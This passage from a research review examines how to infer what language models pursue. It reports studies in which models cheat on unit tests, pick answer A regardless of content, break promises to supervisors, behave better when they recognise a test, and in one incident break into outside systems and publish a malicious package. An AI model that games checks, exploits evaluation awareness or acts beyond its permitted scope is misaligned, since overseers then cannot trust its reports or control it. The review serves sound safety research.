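The approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide ambiguity. Suppose hostility and swearing always appear together in the pairs. The data then determine only the sum of their two weights, so a correct posterior would be long and thin, allowing one weight to be higher if the other is lower. An approximation that assumes independence tends to be narrow in both weights, so the reported volume can shrink while the ambiguity remains. The helpfulness results also suggest that a tight posterior isn't necessarily a good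 one. For the 8B model, the helpfulness posterior was almost as tight as the toxicity posterior, but the helpfulness reward was much worse at ranking texts.

Bou and colleagues next tested for shortcuts by inserting irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The auditor became less certain about the resulting texts. Its uncertainty distinguished these texts from clean ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.71, and an ordinary toxicity classifier was close to guessing.

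This helps identify text on which the inferred reward shouldn't be trusted. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data, but this follows largely from the method, because the variance of a linear reward is itself a kind of squared distance. The keywords were also foreign to the training pairs. A shortcut present throughout the pairs, such as experts always writing shorter sentences, would look familiar, and the auditor could rely on it with little uncertainty.

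### Is retraining the baseline a new environment?

Finally, Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline model on the inferred reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward. With the posterior from the first round, the model learned to answer prompts with fragments such as "Edit. And". From the second round on, its text was fluent, and toxicity fell by an amount they call "comparable" to the fall under the true reward. They show this comparison as curves and don't give final figures. In the original expert training, 12% to 26% of continuations were toxic at the start, and for most models no more than 2% were toxic by the end. For helpfulness, they report how well the inferred reward predicts but don't report any retraining.

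In the AIRL experiments, retraining tested the learned reward because the environment had changed, with a wall moved or a leg disabled. Retraining here involves no such change. The model starts from the same weights as the expert did, and the held-out prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts. With single replies, there are no dynamics to change.

Retraining does change the text that the reward has to score. Optimisation pushes the model towards replies that neither the baseline nor the expert would have written, just as it pushed Tien and colleagues' feeding robot to move its spoon behind the patient's head. The fragments from the first round are a failure of this kind, and a test that only checked predictions on pairs could have missed them. So retraining tests robustness to optimisation rather than transfer.

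A reward that penalises swear words might pass this test as easily as one that penalises hostility. A tester would need prompts that invite polite insults or friendly swearing to tell the two apart. The test also can't distinguish an expert that avoids toxic text from one that writes whatever it predicts the classifier will reward (reward-seeking), since the classifier defines success throughout. Longer conversations, tools and other languages remain untested. Bou and colleagues name the linear reward, the fixed features and the small models as limitations.

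### Separating beliefs from preferences

If a model calls a patient ill when it puts the chance of illness at 20%, it seems to consider a missed illness at least four times as bad as a false alarm. But if it really believes the chance is 60%, it could give the same answer even if it considers a false alarm worse. An observer therefore needs to know the model's beliefs before inferring its preferences.

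Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, get around this by asking for the belief separately. They give a model a patient's details and ask for the probability of a disease. In a separate prompt, they ask it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then find the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explain the decisions, assuming that a lower expected penalty makes a decision more likely. As with β, the scale of the penalties depends on how random the model's decisions are, so only their ratios are meaningful.

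The cases concerned heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying infants. To measure coherence, Yamin and colleagues counted how often a model chose the action with the lowest expected cost, given its stated probabilities. They repeated the count with the costs that the model itself reported when asked, and with its stated probability added to the decision prompt:

| Model | Fitted costs | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs, probability in the prompt |
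|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 94.5% |

The models were fairly coherent but bad at describing their own goals. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the self-reported costs predicted fewer decisions than guessing at random among the three actions would have. Asking about the specific patient instead of the task in general didn't help much. The comparison somewhat favors the fitted costs, because they were estimated from the same decisions they were used to explain. Coherence can also be easy to achieve. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which is perfectly consistent with a very low cost of deferral.

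A model might not act on the probabilities it states. Random errors in these probabilities mattered little, since shifting the probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. Results were also similar when the prompt asking for probabilities specified costs. Neither check rules out the possibility that a model consistently reports one probability and acts on another.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the inferred costs still held after the prompt changed, which is closer to a change of environment than Bou and colleagues' retraining. If the costs are a stable objective, they should predict how much a model's decisions improve when the prompt supplies the correct probability, but the correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 only after the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, which explains the improvement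 after the fact instead of predicting it. Putting a probability in the prompt had made the models act as though deferring had a higher cost.

Telling a model which costs to use worked better, but not reliably. The implied costs usually moved in the right direction, though some moved too little, some moved too far, and a minority moved the wrong way. The improvement had a correlation of 0.56 with the improvement expected if the model had followed the instructions fully.

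Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found a similar dependence on the prompt in a different task. A model had to choose what to say about something such as a bad cake, and the researchers inferred how much weight it gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. Telling models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or kind shifted these weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instructions shifted people's. The text that describes a new environment to a language model can itself change the model's objective, but IRL with several environments assumes that the objective stays fixed.

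### Moving the grid and reading the activations

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubt that Amin and Singh's assumptions, such as optimal behaviour in every new environment, hold for language-model agents. They still varied the environment, but they also examined the model's internal representations. Their agent, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, received a text map of a grid and had to reach a marked square one move at a time. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and in layout from open floors to mazes.

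The agent chose worse moves in larger and denser grids, but reflecting a grid, rotating it, transposing it or swapping start and goal made no significant difference. These changes keep the difficulty the same, so a drop in performance would have suggested habits tied to particular layouts. However, the changes can't distinguish between different goals, because the marked square remains the only thing worth reaching.

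Adding a key made the test more informative. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key in 67% of runs. An agent indifferent to keys would do so about half the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it didn't need, but its training had rewarded opening chests with them. In this test the prompt stated the goal, and the attraction to keys didn't come from that goal.

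A suboptimal move might also come from the model representing the grid incorrectly. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activations. The probe got about 70% of cells right and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, 58% on average were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers conclude that many of the errors come from an inaccurate internal map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. However, one or two of the four possible moves are usually optimal, so random moves would match the reconstructed map perhaps 25% to 50% of the time. In the densest mazes, the model's suboptimal moves matched it only 37% of the time.

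Unlike Yamin and colleagues' method, a probe doesn't rely on the model to report its own beliefs. But the model may not use the information that a probe can extract. Arghal and colleagues tested whether it does by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was in a different place. The agent's moves changed only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had read the map, had no effect.

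## Separating the task from its grader (2025 to 2026)

The keys in Arghal and colleagues' grids competed with a goal that the prompt stated plainly. For a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning, a more serious competitor to the intended objective is whatever its *grader* rewards. The grader scores the agent's output and may be a reward model, a monitor, or a set of unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code gives the right results. An agent may learn to pursue the score itself and do the task only because doing so raises the score.

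In CoinRun, running to the end of the level no longer earned reward once the coin was elsewhere. But an agent that pursues the grader's approval earns reward in every training environment, as long as it can predict what the grader will approve. It behaves exactly like an agent that cares about the task when the grader is right, and scores higher when the grader is wrong. To tell the two agents apart, a tester needs an environment where doing the task and getting the grader's approval require different behaviour.

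### Unit tests that contradict the instructions

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such environments from two existing sets of programming tasks. LiveCodeBench consists of short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench of repairs to real software with many files. They had a language model alter the unit tests to contradict the written task. One task is to write a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, the answer is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3. They instructed the agent to put the written task first and leave the tests alone, so it can pass only by cheating.

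Some tasks have a single wrong expected value like this one. In others, two tests contradict each other, for example when one requires f(2) to be 4 and the other requires it to be 5. Contradictory tests give cleaner evidence because no reading of the task satisfies both, whereas an agent might honestly misread a complicated task in just the way a single wrong test requires.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and on 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short LiveCodeBench problems, it cheated on 2.9% and 1%, respectively. With contradictory tests on SWE-bench, OpenAI's o3 cheated 49% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 50%. The Claude models mostly edited the test files. GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, code that changed its answer based on how many times it had been called, and objects that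 compared as equal to anything. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These rates depend heavily on the prompt. When told only to follow the written task and not to modify the tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests. When also told to stop and report any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. On SWE-bench, which already used a strict prompt, Zhong and colleagues let the agents end a task by asking for human help. This cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

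An agent whose overriding goal was to pass the tests would have cheated whatever the prompt said. GPT-5's cheating seems to have depended on whether it had another acceptable way to finish. It may also have inferred that the user wanted the code to pass, since programmers who supply tests usually do. The strict prompt makes that inference hard to justify, but the benchmark can't rule out that GPT-5 made it.

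A low cheating rate doesn't show what the agent was trying to achieve either. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing because an agent can't tailor its code to tests it has never seen.

### When the right answer is always A

ImpossibleBench tests already trained models with a wrong grader. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) instead trained models with a grader that was right about every example. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer in position A. The grader rewarded the correct option, so a model that just chose A received the same reward as one that solved the problem. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same questions with the answer positions shuffled.

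On 135 new questions with shuffled answer positions, the copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B (a small open model) that had trained on shuffled questions got 67% right and chose A 33% of the time. The copies that had always seen the correct answer at A got 26% right, about what guessing would give, and chose A 99% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size alone wasn't enough, since Llama 3.1 8B fell to 31% and chose A 94% of the time.

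Many of these models could still do the mathematics. Mishra and colleagues looked for cases where the written reasoning reached the correct number but the model then picked the wrong option. For Qwen2.5 3B, a simple search for the number found this in 19% of answers, and a language model acting as judge found it in 66%. The gap between these figures leaves the true frequency uncertain, but neither method found it in more than 6% of answers from the copies trained on shuffled questions.

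The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 77% of the time, up from 27%. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, it picked the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. Further training on shuffled questions reduced the habit unevenly, and two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B copies still chose A on about 84% of the questions from other subjects.

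The training schedule may have made the models unusually likely to learn the shortcut. In the first stage, they had to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and choosing A is far easier than solving a word problem without writing out the steps.

Shuffling the options exposes a model that has learned to choose A. But a model that seeks the grader's approval and understands that the grader checks for correct answers would still solve the shuffled problems. To detect this objective, a tester has to change what the grader rewards, or at least what the model thinks it rewards.

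### Why one belief is not enough

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, took the second route in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is broader than reward hacking, which is using a particular trick to get a high score. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests is reward hacking even if it never considers the grader.

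Some models openly consider the grader. Researchers asked a version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray metadata mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and ignored the user's request. In June 2026, the testing organisation METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up.

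But a model can also act on beliefs about grading without writing them down. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations found signs that the model was aware of grading, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned it. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about grading and observe how it behaves.

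They do this by training the model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages that treat a claim as fact. The claims concern harmless choices of programming style, such as whether code should build a list with a loop or a one-line "comprehension". The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show a model acting on it, because the model being trained might then simply imitate what it had read. Putting the claim in the prompt would be easier, but a model may disbelieve it there or recognise it as a test.

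Suppose a model learns from the documents that the grader rewards comprehensions, and starts writing more of them. It may want the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too and be writing them for the users. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials with models they had trained to please one particular party. They taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. The behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

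### Two mirrored copies

Their solution is to put two parties in conflict and train two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader G rewards a feature f, such as comprehensions, while another party D, such as the developers, wants the opposite, ¬f. The other copy learns the reverse. Let $R_1$ be the share of the first copy's valid answers that have feature f, and $R_2$ the same share for the second copy. The *grader gap* is

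$$R_1 - R_2$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues usually report it as a difference in log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1 - R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1 - R_2}$$

Percentages understate changes near 0% and 100%. A nine-point rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by 1.4, while the same rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11.

A simple model shows why the second copy helps. Let b be the log-odds of f before the model learns anything about either party. Suppose that the grader's preference moves the log-odds up or down by g, and the developers' preference by d. The first copy ends up at b + g − d and the second at b − g + d, so

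$$\Delta_f = 2(g - d)$$

The model's initial preference b cancels, as does any effect the documents have equally on both copies. If the documents had mentioned only the grader, and the model had assumed that the developers agreed, the difference would have been 2(g + d), and a model that followed only its developers' preferences would have looked like a reward-seeker.

Because the gap is relative, it is zero for a model that ignores both parties and also for one that is equally eager to please both. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to its grader.

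### A promise to a supervisor

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive points in a run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, two directions, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law.

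Averaged over 14 coding tasks, the gap between the grader and each of the three other parties grew in the grader's favour during training. Gaps among the other three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The effect was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises.

They then replaced style with honesty. In one task, an agent has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the work without it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. These are the shares of runs in which the agent broke its promise:

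| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

For the late checkpoint, 87% corresponds to odds of 0.87/0.13 = 6.7, and 9% to odds of 0.09/0.91 = 0.099. Their logarithms are 1.90 and −2.31, and the difference is 4.2. (The published method first adds one imaginary run of each kind, to avoid infinite values, but with about 300 runs this hardly matters.)

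In one run that the researchers chose as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. After reasoning that the unit tests would fail if it kept its word, it made the promise and used the tool anyway. A second task, in which the agent comes under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, also had a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

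The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often when it believed that the grader rewards completion as it had before reading any documents. Believing that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient. Such an effect would change b in the formula, and the gap removes that change.

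### Checking the measure on models with known aims

Nobody knows what objectives o3's checkpoints were pursuing, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose objectives they had set. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, one to satisfy the grader, one to satisfy the users and one to satisfy the leadership. On short Python problems, every version favoured the party it had been trained to satisfy. For example, the version trained to satisfy the grader favoured it over users by 81 points.

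On the other three tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its new aim least well of the three trained versions. That explanation is plausible, and the version did lean more towards users than the original did. But a tester who didn't know its history would have reached the wrong conclusion on three of the four tasks.

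They also borrowed two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the unit tests. The average gap in the grader's favour on comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 points to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of editing them would not explain why these models changed their programming style.

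Højmark and colleagues use this result both to validate the measure and to conclude that training on reward hacking makes models more reward-seeking. It can't fully support both, because it validates the measure only if the cheating models are reward-seekers, and the evidence for that comes mainly from the measure.

### Changing the environment the model believes in

Amin and Singh's experimenter rebuilt the maze and let the expert see the new walls. In these newer tests, the task stays the same and the experimenter changes what the model believes about its surroundings. This solves the problem that a language model in a new environment may carry on as before because it hasn't noticed the change. It also partly answers Bellot and colleagues' objection that behaviour in a new setting depends on unknown beliefs, because the experimenter supplies the belief that matters.

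As with IRL from several environments, the comparison works only if the objective stays fixed while the environment changes. Training on 20 million tokens of invented documents produces a new model, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly check what else the training changed. They also can't be sure that a model recalls both parties' preferences equally well. In one of their examples, the late checkpoint recalled which quotation marks the grader liked but not what the leadership wanted. A gap can then arise because the model recalls one party's preferences more easily, even if it gives both parties equal weight.

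Højmark and colleagues argue that differences between the documents can't explain a change from one checkpoint to the next, since every checkpoint was given the same documents. This argument holds only if all the checkpoints react to those differences in the same way. A model that has spent longer in training with automatic graders might believe or recall documents about graders more readily. The researchers examined several such explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the trend.

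The evidence for the trend comes from one training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a blogger writing as vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just reflect a poor set-up.

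A large gap also doesn't show why the model seeks approval. It may value approval for its own sake, or want it to avoid retraining so it can pursue another goal later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. A test in which the grader's criteria conflict with the developers' wishes may give the same result for many of these motivations.

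### Why varied training can favour reward-seeking

Training can spread a trait that it doesn't directly reward. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and these succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its success, their share grows to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.45), or 15%. Evolutionary biologists describe such changes with the Price equation, which relates the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied the equation to reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the reward depended only on the quality of an answer, and the equation closely tracked the spread of a separate trait that was correlated with quality. A trait that appeared in no answers could not spread, however useful it would have been.

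Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a general framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common.

*Physics of RL* puts forward the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and uses a toy model to show how this could happen. In a given environment, let p be the chance that the agent reasons about its reward, s its average reward when it does, and l its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Its overall average is

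$$p\,s + (1 - p)\,l$$

Training adjusts p and l to raise this average. Each depends on an underlying number through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1. The slopes of the average with respect to those two numbers, which set how fast training moves them, are

$$p(1-p)(s-l) \quad \text{for } p, \qquad (1-p)\,l(1-l) \quad \text{for } l$$

If p = 0.001, s = 0.8 and l = 0.3, the push on reward-seeking is about 0.0005 and the push on the local skill is 0.21, roughly 420 times as strong. In a single environment, the local skill improves until reward-seeking has no advantage left, and reward-seeking stays rare.

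If training covers 1,000 such environments and reward-seeking carries over from each one to all the others, its pushes add up to 0.5. Local skills that don't carry over still get only 0.21 each. Dividing a fixed training budget among the environments shrinks both pushes equally, so reward-seeking keeps its lead. If it had started ten times rarer, it would have needed about ten times as many environments. The simulations in *Physics of RL* showed a similar pattern, in which more variety could make up for a lower starting frequency.

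Arithmetic and careful debugging, like reward-seeking, are useful in many environments. If they transfer as well as reward-seeking does, training in more varied environments gives reward-seeking no special advantage. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models in four games with loopholes. The models often learned to exploit them, sometimes while their ordinary scores held steady or improved, but the exploits transferred to other games only in limited ways. Nobody has yet shown in a full-scale training run that adding environments increases reward-seeking.

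Varied training can correct other proxy goals, such as running to the corner of a maze. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues' adversary, which looks for levels where the agent earns less than the best possible reward, would find none for a competent reward-seeker, even among levels where the reward is wrong.

Variety in testing has a different purpose from variety in training, because a test doesn't have to reward anything. But a tester who changes the layout, the tools and the subject will catch the model that always chooses A and miss the reward-seeker, unless some of the tests separate the grader from the task. Adding those tests to the training set would not show which objective an agent had learned. If developers rewarded agents for reporting the flawed tests in ImpossibleBench's contradictory tasks, an agent that cares about the written task would report them, and so would an agent that had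 learned what the grader now rewards.

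## New settings, and agents that recognise a test (2025 to 2026)

Developers who reward an agent for reporting flawed unit tests hope it will also become honest about broken tools and failed experiments. They can't train an agent in every setting where people will use it, so they depend on good behaviour carrying over to new settings.

### From chat to agents

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in real Anthropic coding environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also attempted sabotage and cooperated with malicious users, which nobody had rewarded. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but the misbehaviour persisted in agentic tasks, where the model uses tools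 over many steps. Testing only with chat prompts would have missed this misbehaviour, just as testing the CoinRun agent only with the coin at the right-hand end would have missed its flaw. Making the safety training more varied was one of the remedies that worked.

An OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure. They mixed a small amount of this material into an otherwise standard training run and compared the result with a model that had the same starting point and amount of training, but without the conversations. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 other benchmarks, which covered areas including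 deception, reward hacking, harmful agentic behaviour and health advice. This count does not distinguish small gains from large ones.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested in two ways how far the traits would carry over. When they left all conversations about health and science out of the training data, the model still improved on health evaluations that used doctors' marking criteria. A model trained only on health conversations improved on tests of reward hacking and deception that were unrelated to health.

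They also tried to undo the training. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona lowered its scores less than those of the comparison model, while prompts asking for more helpful health answers worked equally well on both. Further training on bad medical advice damaged the model's conduct outside health far less than it damaged that of a second comparison model. But the second model had had no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from this particular training. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that separating these two explanations needs more work.

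The two studies are compatible. MacDiarmid and colleagues first trained bad conduct into their model on agentic tasks, and chat prompts then had to remove it. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model had no such training to undo. Their benchmarks used different grading procedures from the training, so the model probably hadn't merely adapted to one grader. But the 44 improvements don't show whether it learned honesty as an objective or learned what people who write alignment benchmarks tend to reward.

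### Lost skill can look like a changed goal

Shah and colleagues counted a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was still capable of the intended task. Language-model agents often lose that capability when the setting changes. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. These are the changes in score, in points out of 100, for the model with 7 billion parameters:

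| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | +58 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +15 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | +47 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (a grid world) | +22 | −3.2 |

Skill transferred well within an environment. Training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised the score on the hard ones by 60 points. Most of the gain from training disappeared when the environment changed.

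The agent trained in BabyAI did worst, and its WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that the agent came to depend on a list of valid actions, which BabyAI provides at every step and WebShop doesn't. If so, the agent could fail to buy what the user asked for while still trying to fulfil the request. But the missing list can't fully explain the drop, because the same training raised the WebShop score of the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model from 15.3 to 28.4. That model's score fell in ALFWorld instead, from 13.2 to 4.5.

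A tester could check the explanation by giving the agent a list of valid actions in WebShop too. If it then shopped correctly, it had lost a skill and not a goal. Training it further in WebShop would be less informative, because WebShop's reward would correct a wrong goal as well as teach the missing skill. Xi and colleagues found that such further training works well. An agent trained first in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, slightly more than one trained only there, and its WebShop performance hardly dropped.

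These were small models, and larger ones may carry more skill from one setting to another. But anyone testing an agent has to rule out errors of this kind. In WebShop, agents trained elsewhere lost track of what they had seen or done in 21.9% of their failures, compared with 4.3% for agents trained there.

### What changes when the model knows

Every test that changes the environment relies on the objective staying the same. This can fail if a language model recognises that it is being tested, because the model may then behave one way in all tests and another way outside them.

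The size of the problem depends on two differences. Suppose the model judges that it is in a test in a share $q_T$ of tests and, mistakenly, in a share $q_U$ of real uses. It misbehaves at rate $b_T$ when it thinks it is in a test and at rate $b_R$ when it thinks the situation is real. If nothing else differs, the rate of misbehaviour in tests minus the rate in real use is

$$(q_T - q_U)(b_T - b_R)$$

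Suppose the model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 10% of real uses for tests. It misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. It will then misbehave in 2.9% of tests and 18.1% of real uses. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind will only make the estimate of the 2.9% more precise.

The model's objective does not have to change. A model that always wants to avoid retraining has a reason to behave well wherever it expects its developers to look. Whether or not the objective changes, the model's behaviour fits a harmless objective in every test environment, so comparing those environments cannot distinguish it from a model that really has one.

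### How often models suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and if a model had the same suspicion in 96% of real uses, there would be no gap between tests and real use. But the suspicion was absent in very few tests, so a tester can't discard the others and keep enough to draw conclusions.

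*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined transcripts of behavioural audits using tools for interpreting the model's internal activations, and a judge scored how strongly the readings linked test recognition to a particular choice. The readings showed such a link in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of recognition's effect on behaviour. In terms of the formula, Anthropic has worked on $q_T$, but $b_T - b_R$ remains unknown.

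Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a statement that a scenario was probably fictional.

### What recognition does to behaviour

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured the effect by adding one line to a task with a tempting shortcut, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 rarely cheated on most of the other tasks designed to tempt it, but it exploited the flaws in an ordinary programming benchmark. Its low rates may therefore partly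 reflect an ability to recognise such tests. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied long tasks in which an OpenAI agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. They compared six models' success rates in safety tests with their success rates on comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

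An experiment supported this explanation. Telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's real objective and telling it a false one both changed its success rate substantially, but in opposite directions. So $b_T$ varies with what the model thinks the testers want.

This may also explain why peralice's one line had such a large effect. The line told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to stating the objective. The two results also came from different models and tasks, so they do not have to agree.

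Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers. A model may take the goal to be a high score if it concludes it is in a capability test, or good behaviour if it suspects an alignment test.

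### Taking the real world for a test

A model can also make the opposite mistake and believe that a real situation is a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

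In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most people use to install Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To check whether the evidence supported this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of information the model had received, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

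If the false belief caused the conduct, correcting it should have stopped the conduct. Anthropic tested this by going back to a point in the transcript, editing the evidence, and running the model again. Strengthening the evidence that the system was real, just before the model committed to the malicious package, raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%. The model stopped using its original route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

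The model's own recent actions seem to have mattered more. Reminding it which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, and 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

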